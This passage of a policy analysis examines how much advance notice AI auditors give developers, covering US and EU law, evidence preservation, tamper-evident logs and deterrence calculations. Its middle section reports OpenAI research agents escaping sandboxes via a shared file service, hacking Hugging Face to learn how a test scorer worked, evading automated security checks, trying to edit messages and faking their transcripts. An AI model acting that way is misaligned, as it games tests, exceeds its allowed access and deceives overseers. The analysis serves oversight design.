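The record-keeping rules mostly cover the audit report. Illinois requires a developer to keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. The federal bill has the same rule for its annual audit. It also requires the largest developers and their verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Logs that a verifier relied on should therefore survive, but neither text requires a developer to keep its logs before anyone asks for them. The federal bill also omits this record-keeping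 duty from its list of violations that carry a fine, perhaps by mistake. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, but it would be of little use once the logs were gone.

Neither text makes it an offence to obstruct an auditor or to warn colleagues that one is coming. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. It lists failing to have an audit as a violation, but not refusing an auditor access. To punish a company that hired an auditor and then withheld its logs, the state would have to argue that no proper audit had taken place. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level of assurance might cost $1 million or more, so a thorough audit might cost a company about as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to have one.

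The federal fines increase daily, but a company that barely met the spending threshold for a licensed verifier would be spending about $9 million a day on AI. It could afford a week of fines for refusing access, and might choose to pay them if the logs were damaging enough. An injunction would probably deter it more than the fines.

The Illinois Act is stricter than the federal bill about lying. It forbids materially false statements about a developer's catastrophic risks or its compliance with its safety plan, and does not limit this to public statements, so it probably covers lies to an auditor. The federal bill's ban on false statements covers certain published reports and the reports developers send to the government after an assessment. The Illinois Act also protects employees who report violations, which could help with the kind of tidying up seen at Upper Big Branch, because an employee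 may know that a safeguard was off until the day before the audit.

The federal bill could stop the Illinois audits before they begin. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. Illinois might argue that obligations it enacted earlier are not new, but a court might not accept that argument because the bill would also bar states from enforcing such laws.

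### The White House Accord

The first outside auditors may arrive well before 2028. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 must hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore sign a contract with its auditor before it knows the standards.

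Because the pledges are voluntary, each company will probably agree on the terms of access with its auditor, including any notice period. An auditor competing for the work may not want to ask for unannounced visits.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented example of an invited review after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when the company was training research models it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep most of them apart. They could download software through a service called Artifactory, and found they could also leave files there for one another. On 12 May an agent left a note asking the others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used Artifactory to reach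 the internet.

By 4 July the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. On 8 July agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Some of its tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

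Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. About 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to the public.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. According to The Decoder, by then the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

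California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Illinois Act similarly counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model. Under that Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours of learning the facts, and the Under Secretary could have required an outside assessment. It is less clear when the 72 hours would have started, since one team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

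### Which records survived

Rebuilding Artifactory in early July also wiped the first message board. OpenAI says this was a side effect of the repair and that the managers handling the incident did not know the board existed. OpenAI quotes from the agents' transcripts from May, so at least some of those survived. But the first board's messages were gone before anyone outside the company knew there was anything to investigate.

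A surprise inspection in late July would not have recovered them, and a preservation order would have come too late. A standing rule that engineers copy a system before they wipe it might have helped. Such a rule would also cover people who destroy evidence without realising it is evidence, a case the evidence-destruction exception does not address.

The second board was better preserved. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the day it made the connection with Hugging Face and nine days before the outside investigators arrived. The copy held about 20 million files and directories. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", which the agents used to mark their messages, and examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher.

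The agents had a chance to tamper with the board before OpenAI copied it. By 19 July they had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but did not see any of them succeed. The researchers think it unlikely that agents materially changed the copy, but cannot rule it out.

Some agents had also looked for ways to fake or erase their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended. They developed a technique that made it look as if they had run a different command. The investigators found successful fakes, all small and obvious tests of the technique, in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

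This is the best evidence so far that AI agents might interfere with records if they expect somebody to check them. The agents were trying to pass a test, not responding to an inspection, so a notice from an auditor might not have the same effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans. Still, a developer that expects an inspection has some reason to keep its logs and the notice where its agents cannot reach them.

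OpenAI also preserved the internal research model, but took it out of use, encrypted it and restricted access. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but could not query it or repeat the experiment. A preservation order might have had the same result, since it keeps evidence intact but does not entitle anyone to examine it.

### Who chose what the investigators saw

OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it officially began on 26 June but that they concentrated on the later week. Neither period covers how the trouble began in May or how the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July.

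OpenAI also chose the first transcripts it gave the investigators, about 285 in all, by searching its records for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's infrastructure. This kind of search finds agents that took part in the attack but may miss agents that used the board for something else. The investigators were originally supposed to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. If they had left then, they would have had only these transcripts.

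They pointed out the gaps in two private reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. OpenAI had found these with a much simpler search, which selected every agent in the relevant tests whose transcript mentioned the board's location between 7 and 13 July. A rule like this gives the company less room to influence the result than a search for whatever it considers suspicious.

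The investigators then checked how complete the new set of transcripts was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. An auditor could use the same method elsewhere, because a company that removes a record from one system may overlook traces of it in another. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, and a company determined to deceive could have removed records from both. Hugging Face's logs would provide a more independent check.

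The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and sometimes interpreting the agents' behaviour too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. An auditor using another company's model would avoid part of this problem, if the developer allowed a competitor's model to read its logs.

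OpenAI had the right to redact the published report, except for the investigators' general description of the terms. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and removed some background on how the main model had been trained and used.

The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. States hesitate to request chemical weapons inspections for a related reason, since they too must keep dealing with the party they would be accusing.

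OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. It ran to 37 pages and the outside report to 91, according to Fortune. OpenAI's report says that the company hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, and that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

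Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for inviting them early and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. However, a reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law that makes companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

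The critics are right about the terms, but OpenAI's cooperation produced far more evidence than an auditor could have gathered in a one- or two-day surprise visit. OpenAI had more than a week to delete records before the investigators arrived, and there is no sign that it did. It had already admitted its involvement and knew that Hugging Face had its own logs. A company whose agents had broken only into its own systems would have less reason to preserve its records.

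### Assurance levels and surprise visits

Brundage and colleagues reserve short-notice and unannounced inspections for the highest of their four levels of assurance, and do not say how short the notice should be. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so an audit could meet their current recommendations without short-notice or unannounced inspections.

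The highest level is meant to be strict enough even for a future agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously, take some of its chips apart to look for tampering, and pay rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. By the paper's estimate, either of the two upper levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is little for a frontier developer. Much of the technology is not ready, which is a harder problem than the cost.

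A surprise visit needs much less technology than the other items on this list. An auditor can arrive unannounced with a laptop, provided the contract allows it and someone at the site can open the systems. The proposal does not explain why such visits have to wait for tamper-evident logs and special hardware. One possible reason is that an auditor who cannot tell whether a log is genuine gains little by seeing it sooner. That argument is good if a company falsifies its records all year, but weaker if it would alter them only when it knew an inspection was coming.

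The lower levels also make it harder for a company to prepare for an audit. At the second level, auditors would compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model on sale, so a company could not easily substitute a safer one for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that keep the company from seeing or influencing the auditors' tests, so it would know when the auditors were coming but not what they would try.

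The OpenAI review does not fit neatly into one level. The investigators saw raw transcripts and interviewed nine researchers in some depth, which is more than a first-level audit usually provides. But they spent only days, whereas a second-level audit would take months, and they had to assume that OpenAI was not deceiving them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would stay at a company for much longer than six days. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. They cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. They do not discuss advance notice.

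Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment to unannounced visits. How far continuous assessment removes the need for notice depends on whether evaluators can open the records themselves. The investigators at OpenAI worked on the company's premises, but they used datasets that OpenAI's staff had assembled and had to ask when they wanted more. Each request told the company what they were looking for before they saw it. An embedded evaluator working on those terms would also give the company notice with every request.

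## A worked example: one day's notice at a training cluster

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday an AI developer learns that auditors will arrive at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips and has just finished training a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The auditors want to know how much computing the developer used, whether it tested the same model that it sells, and whether it ran the safety tests it promised. All figures for the developer in this example are illustrative.

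How much the day's warning matters depends on how fast each kind of evidence could disappear, whether anyone would notice, and who else has a copy.

| Evidence | How fast it could disappear | Would the loss show? | Who else has a copy or a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weeks | Yes | Supplier, owner of the data centre |
| Accounts of computing use | Minutes | Yes, if auditors check outside records | Power company, supplier, owner of the data centre |
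| Model weights | Minutes | Only if someone recorded a fingerprint earlier | Usually nobody |
| Logs | Minutes | Only if they are tamper-evident or someone has a copy | Sometimes a cloud or security company |
| Safeguard settings | Minutes | Only if the system logs changes | Usually nobody |

### A month of electricity

The developer reports that its largest training run used 10^26 operations, which is also the threshold in the Illinois law. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity. The run therefore took about 29 days:

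10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster used about 104,000 megawatt-hours in that time. The power company has the meter readings, and the chip supplier has the invoices. Even if the developer deleted its records on Monday afternoon, the auditors could establish on Tuesday that a very large cluster had been busy for a month.

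The auditors would have more trouble establishing how much computing the cluster had done. If the chips had used 30 percent of their capacity over the same 29 days, the total would be 0.75 × 10^26 operations. At 50 percent it would be 1.25 × 10^26. The electricity bill might look much the same in both cases, although only the second run would cross the legal threshold. The cluster might also have spent the month answering users' questions instead of training a model. The auditors would need the developer's logs to settle either point.

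*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed creating better evidence in advance. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how the run produced those snapshots. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this kind of logging on chips was one to five years away. It also suggested rerunning parts of the training at a data centre that both sides trust.

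### Seven minutes for the weights

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. If the auditors can read them at 5 gigabytes a second, they can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights in 400 seconds, or about seven minutes, without taking them away.

The auditors cannot tell from a fingerprint taken on Tuesday what happened on Monday, though, unless they have an older one for comparison. They also cannot check whether the weights are genuine by retraining the model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that training a model twice by the same procedure on the same machines gives different weights, because small differences in rounding and scheduling build up over millions of steps.

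The developer must therefore record fingerprints while it trains. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes software that does this and lets a verifier check the files later, though so far it handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific research, records one fingerprint for all the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each pass through the training data. A checker can then rerun selected segments of the training. The method adapts an older one that other researchers later fooled, so auditors would also want other evidence.

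The developer has a good reason not to destroy its finished weights, since the training run cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developer would lose much less by deleting an intermediate checkpoint that had failed a safety test, and probably nobody outside the company would have a copy.

### Logs that show when something is missing

A developer can delete logs about as fast as a suspect could dispose of the drugs in *Banks*, and the deletion may leave nothing behind comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors found at Kalaye Electric. Whether the auditors notice on Tuesday that logs are missing depends mostly on how the developer kept its logs before Monday.

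In a common type of tamper-evident log, each new entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes, removes or inserts an entry, the fingerprints stop matching at that point. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a log of this kind with 2,000 random alterations, and the software detected all of them. Recording an event took tens of microseconds. At 50 microseconds each, a million events an hour would take a cluster 50 seconds of computing time to record.

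The developer should also send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, perhaps every hour. Otherwise the auditors can check only that the log is internally consistent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a design like Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

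Like the seal in Munich, a tamper-evident log would show that someone had interfered with it but not what was there before. It also cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it, or whether the system left anything out. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests a way of recording an AI system's decisions, cautions that logging can support oversight but does not by itself fulfil a company's legal duties.

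### When breaking the rules pays

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule:

p × q × F > G

Here p is the probability of an inspection, q is the probability that the violation is still visible when the inspectors look, F is the penalty and G is the developer's gain from the violation. Suppose G is $100 million and F is $1 billion. The table shows what happens if a day's notice reduces q from 0.9 to 0.3.

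| Situation | p | q | F ($ million) | Expected penalty ($ million) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation likely to stay visible | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 180 | Yes |
| Violation likely to disappear | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 60 | No |
| Same, with more inspections | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 102 | Yes |
| Same, with a larger penalty | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1,700 | 102 | Yes |

To make up for the notice, the authority would have to raise the probability of an inspection above 0.33 or the penalty above $1,667 million. If it changed neither, deterrence in this example would hold only while q, the probability that the violation stays visible, was above 0.5.

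The value of q depends on the violation. An undeclared month-long training run would show up in the electricity bill, so q might stay near 0.9 even with a week's notice. If the developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run, the only evidence may be logs and people's memories, and 0.3 is more plausible. One day's notice could therefore ruin an inspection for the skipped test without harming a check for undeclared training on the same visit.

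Actual penalties vary widely. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, so the expected fine in this example would be $180,000 even with q at 0.9. No rule about notice could make so small a fine deter a company from a $100 million gain. The European Union's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be about $1 billion for a company with $33 billion in turnover. Lost customers and lawsuits could add to either figure.

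The formula covers a single inspection, but inspections recur. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar case in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls on personal data and has an 80 percent chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three annual audits. That calculation assumes each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault, which doesn't hold if someone deleted a log before the first audit, because the log will still be missing at the third.

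A larger penalty can also be less useful than the formula suggests, because inspectors may respond by inspecting less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties", a result from the mathematical study of inspections. It applies when inspections are costly and inspectors choose how often to make them. In the standard model, the drop in inspections cancels out the deterrent effect of the higher penalty, so how often the inspected party breaks the rules depends only on the inspectors' own costs and rewards. Later researchers have disputed how well the result holds when the model includes repeated rounds or more players. A law can avoid the problem by fixing the number of inspections, as the Mine Act does.

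### Catching a false answer without surprise

Auditors can also raise q by seeing more of the model. The best recent evidence is Goyal and colleagues' November 2026 experiment on swapped answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that took five numbers and answered yes or no. For each query, they prepared the honest answer and a dishonest one borrowed from a different input. The dishonest answer was always the opposite but had about the same confidence, which made it hard to spot.

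The researchers trained the auditor, itself a small neural network, to tell the two apart using about 1,050 of the classifiers, then tested it on about 240 others. They varied its size from 500 to 100,000 parameters and gave it between 1 and 1,400 queries per model to learn from. At the lowest level of access, it received only the yes-or-no answers. At higher levels, it also had access to the raw score behind each answer, and then to the model's three hidden layers, which do the intermediate calculations.

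The researchers scored the auditor by how often it rated a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answers, the auditor scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or how many queries it had. The table gives the average gain from each further step in access.

| What the auditor could also see | Average gain in score |
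|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.08 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| First hidden layer | 0.05 |

More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger auditor seldom helped. The gains add up to about 0.19, so even with full access the average auditor was far from perfect. That average, however, includes auditors that had very few queries to learn from.

Auditors who can see inside the model should have this advantage whether or not they gave notice. But the experiment did not test the recovery of deleted logs, and a score of this kind cannot be used as a value for q. The tools may also fail on new tricks. In a separate test on four large language models, Goyal and colleagues found that their best-equipped lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types.

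### Protecting the records on Monday

The notice could arrive with a preservation order. Otherwise, if the developer's systems automatically delete logs after 30 days, they would delete another day's worth on Monday night without anyone intending it. The order should require the developer to suspend automatic deletion and should list the logs and checkpoints the auditors want. A court can issue such an order, and so can a regulator with that power, but a hired auditor would have to put an equivalent duty in the contract.

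A dispute over ChatGPT's logs gives some idea of how this works with a real AI company. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the general duty to keep the logs ended that September. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony. These are one side's allegations, but the dispute shows how long people can argue about what a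 company kept when only the company has the full records.

Criminal law gives the developer's staff a stronger reason to leave the logs alone. Under section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal matter can go to prison for up to 20 years, according to FindLaw's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*. The Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model instruction for juries, sets out what prosecutors must prove:

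1. The defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or tangible object.
2. The defendant intended to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, actual or contemplated, of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

An engineer who deleted logs on Monday expecting an investigation could be guilty even if none was under way. Obstruction need not have been the engineer's only aim, and the engineer need not have known that the matter was federal. But the prosecution has to prove that the records were actually destroyed or concealed, and a tamper-evident log could supply that proof. In a case that the Ninth Circuit cites, a man had meant to delete some emails, but the government could not show that he had succeeded, and he was acquitted.

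Section 1519 may not cover every AI audit. The audits under the White House accord are private arrangements, so a prosecutor would have to connect the deleted logs to a matter within a federal agency's authority. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify, because the FBI investigates computer crime. An ordinary check on whether a company had followed its own safety plan might not, at least until Congress gives a federal agency a role in such audits. Section 1519 also does not cover someone who switches on a neglected safeguard before the auditors arrive, because that person has not tampered with a record.

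Section 1519 also does not require a company to create logs. The Justice Department has begun to put some pressure on companies to do so. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum that Attorney General Todd Blanche issued on 3 December. Under the memorandum, prosecutors judging a company's compliance programme should ask whether its records reliably show what people told an AI system to do and what the system did, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. If the company chose an arrangement under which its AI provider stores no prompts or outputs, prosecutors should consider whether that choice was reasonable given the risks. The memorandum creates no new legal duties, so a company can still lawfully keep very few records.

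The safest protection is a copy that the developer cannot delete. If the cluster sends its logs to a separate company as it creates them, a deletion on Monday affects only the developer's own set. The developer should encrypt the copy and leave the key with a third party. If no such copy exists, the auditors could have the system make a locked copy at nine on Monday, much as under an English imaging order, but only if they arranged the connection beforehand.

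These measures change the deterrence calculation only if the authority treats missing records seriously. Suppose the developer has tamper-evident logs and deletes the entries about the skipped test. The auditors can still see that entries are missing, even though they can no longer see the violation. If the penalty for an unexplained gap is also $1 billion, and the auditors have a 90 percent chance of noticing either the violation or the gap, the expected penalty goes back up to $180 million. If the penalty for a gap is small, the developer may still prefer to delete the entries. The authority would also need a fair way to hear innocent explanations, such as disk failure.

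### What a surprise visit would cost

If the auditors had arrived on Tuesday without warning, they would have had a better chance of finding the logs intact, but the visit could have cost the developer money. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $200,000 an hour to run. If a visitor accidentally crashed a training run and the last checkpoint was half an hour old, the developer would lose about $100,000 of work, plus the time to restart. Stopping the cluster for a whole day would cost $4.8 million. The auditors could avoid most of this risk by reading saved logs and checkpoints and leaving the live run alone. Inspecting the chips would be more disruptive, but that could wait, because the chips would still be there the following week.

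The security risk is harder to estimate. At the speed in the example, someone with access could copy the weights in the same seven minutes that an auditor needs to fingerprint them. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and they suspect many more cases. The developer could approve auditors months ahead and give them access that lets them compute fingerprints but not copy anything. Technology that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation is less mature. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

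Absent staff would mostly delay the auditors. One engineer on call could probably open the log system within an hour or two, but the manager who approved the model's release might be on a plane. The auditors could copy the logs on Tuesday and come back on Thursday for the interviews. The people they wanted to question would then have two days to agree on a story, but the auditors could check it against the logs.

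## What the cases share, and which parts of the rule fit AI audits

| Regime | Default notice | What changes the default | Who decides | What protects evidence meanwhile | Penalty for interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police search, US | Announcement at the door, then seconds | Reasonable suspicion of danger, futility or lost evidence | Officers or a judge; a court can review it later | Only the shortness of the wait | Criminal charges |
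| Workplace inspection, US | None | Imminent danger or a practical need | OSHA's area director | 24-hour limit in most cases; workers' representative also hears | Up to six months in prison for a tip-off |
| Mine inspection, US | None | Almost nothing | Congress, in the statute | Nothing, once word gets out | Up to six months in prison for a tip-off |
| English search order | Ordinary notice of a lawsuit | Very strong case, serious damage, real risk of destruction | A judge | Supervising solicitor; copying | Fine or prison for contempt |
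| EU competition inspection | None | No exception needed | European Commission; EU courts afterwards | Seals; copying | Up to 1% of turnover |
| Nuclear safeguards | Two hours to a week | Random choice of some visits | IAEA | Cameras, seals, accounts of material | No fine; report to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival, up to 120 before entry | Nothing | Treaty; OPCW's council can stop a visit | Watch on the exits, after up to a day | No fine; action by other states |
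| EU AI Act, models | A request with a deadline | Nothing, though the deadline can be short | European Commission | No express duty to preserve | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Private AI audit, US | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the contract says | Developer and auditor | Whatever the contract says | Usually none; up to $1 million a day for refusing access under the federal bill |

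Notice is usually shortest where evidence can disappear fastest. Police looking for drugs wait seconds, and mine inspectors give no warning because a crew can tidy up in half an hour. Nuclear inspectors can give a week's notice at a reactor because uranium is hard to hide and their cameras keep running. The chemical weapons timetable is an exception, probably because governments would not have accepted less notice. The AI Act's rules on models are another exception, since logs can disappear in minutes but the European Commission has to send the provider a decision with a time limit before it gets access.

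Few of these regimes require anyone to suspect that evidence will disappear. American police must show grounds for that suspicion before they skip the announcement, and English claimants must do so to get a search order. Workplace, mine and competition inspectors arrive unannounced without needing such grounds.

In the established regimes, the company or person facing the visit does not choose the notice period, but a hired AI auditor has to negotiate it with the company under audit.

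### From the front door to the data centre

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the knock-and-announce rule to AI audits. The rule requires an officer at the door to say who he is and why he has come, and then to wait. Considering these two steps separately makes it easier to judge how well the rule would fit.

Identification matters even more at a data centre than at a house, because a thief could pose as an auditor to copy the weights. The reasons for waiting before entering are weaker. A householder may need to get dressed, or may mistake the police for burglars and reach for a gun, but nobody lives in a data centre and its staff are on shift. Its logs may contain conversations more private than anything in most homes. Limiting what auditors may read would protect the people who wrote them, who are not on site and so would not benefit from a week's warning to the company.

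The rule also depends on officers being able to break the door down. An auditor can't, because the records are encrypted and password-protected, and someone at the developer has to unlock them. Even a government with legal powers would usually have to ask. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that would make developers provide code, training data and model weights on request. A right to enter without asking is therefore little use to an auditor. It would be more useful to give the developer a deadline to answer, perhaps an hour, and treat silence after that as a refusal.

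The officers in *Banks* waited 15 to 20 seconds, and a week's notice is more than 30,000 times as long. The Supreme Court judged that wait by how fast someone could dispose of the evidence. If auditors used the same measure, they would give a developer a few minutes' warning before securing its logs. A developer that wants a week would need a different argument.

Police also tend to search a house once, whereas auditors may return to a developer every year, so the developer can prepare long before anyone picks a date. Repeat visits help auditors too, because they can take a fingerprint of the logs one year and use it the next year to check whether those logs have changed. But a developer that expects yearly audits can decide to keep few details in its records all year, and surprise visits would not prevent that.

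The last difference is that a routine audit starts without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Before police arrive with a search warrant, a judge has found good reason to think there is evidence of a crime inside, which makes it fairly easy to suspect that the occupants will destroy that evidence.

### Notice unless there is a reason against it

The AI proposal closest in structure to the knock-and-announce rule may be *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI. Under it, government examiners would mainly review developers on a schedule, but a safety incident or a whistleblower's report could prompt an extra "for-cause" examination. The blueprint does not specify how much notice a developer would get before either kind, so examiners could still announce a for-cause examination a week ahead.

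Giving notice by default has several advantages. Most visits will probably be to companies that are not about to delete anything, and notice lets those companies have the right engineers ready. Requiring auditors to explain why they want to skip notice discourages them from using surprise to harass a company they dislike. A developer that is treated fairly in ordinary years may also be more willing to volunteer information.

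The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has stricter rules for suspected secret sites. A government could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI work. If the treaty's Executive Council approved, the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face at most 20 such inspections a year.

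That timetable is much faster than the one for chemical weapons, and it allows a watch on the site from the start. But the council has to approve an inspection by consensus, so a single member could presumably block it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, three quarters of the council have to vote against an inspection to stop it. Guards at the gate also wouldn't see anyone deleting logs.

The main difficulty with any exception of this kind is getting the evidence needed to use it. Even with evidence, an authority may hesitate to make the accusation, as states have under the chemical weapons treaty.

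### Surprise as normal practice

Nobody prominent in the AI debate seems to want today's audits to be unannounced by default. Brundage and colleagues call for "regular unannounced inspections", but only at the highest of their four levels of assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls physical inspection the most straightforward way to verify what a data centre is doing, and the one with the strongest precedent. It mentions both periodic and surprise visits but doesn't favour either.

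There is still a good argument for surprise inspections. Apart from continuous access, they are the only approach here that deals well with companies tidying up before auditors arrive. If auditors choose one of 250 working days at random, then at the start of the year the chance that they will come the next day is 0.4 percent. A company that wants its safeguards on when they arrive has to keep them on all year. Nobody has to accuse the company of anything, and every developer gets the same treatment.

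The burden of an audit depends on what the auditors do when they arrive. An auditor who copies logs and leaves causes the developer little trouble, while one who demands interviews with people who are on holiday wastes everybody's time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give a more general warning about intrusive checks in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. If a law applies only to models above a set amount of training compute, they argue, companies may try to stay just below it. Regulators may then audit how companies train their models, which would place a heavy burden on both sides without a matching gain in safety. They propose regulating large developers as companies, whatever the size of their models. That would remove one reason for such audits, but a regulator would still need to know whether the company had followed its safety plan.

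A surprise inspection also cannot expose a record that was false from the beginning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that physical inspections cannot provide continuous monitoring. The case for surprise seems strong for logs and safeguard settings, but it is weak for chips because they will still be there a week later.

### Whatever the developer agrees to

The White House accord leaves notice to the companies and their auditors, and other American proposals also rely on cooperation. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the administration has no authority to require developers to submit models for vetting before release, and propose a voluntary route through existing federal agencies. Their proposal concerns tests of models, not site visits. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would build on state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, according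 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If that meant copying the Illinois audit rules, the notice period would still be set by contract.

Developers have reasons to want control over access. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send queries to a model may be able to extract its training data, train a copy on its answers or bypass its safeguards. They suggest that auditors could accept less access to the model's internals if companies gave them more data or computing power in return. A willing company may also show auditors far more than a law would require, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

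Security and trade secrets mostly justify control over who comes, where they work and what they take away, and auditors and developers can agree on all of that months ahead without setting a date. Bargaining also has limits, since the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to insist on a long notice period, and no number of extra queries will replace a deleted log.

### Auditors who never leave

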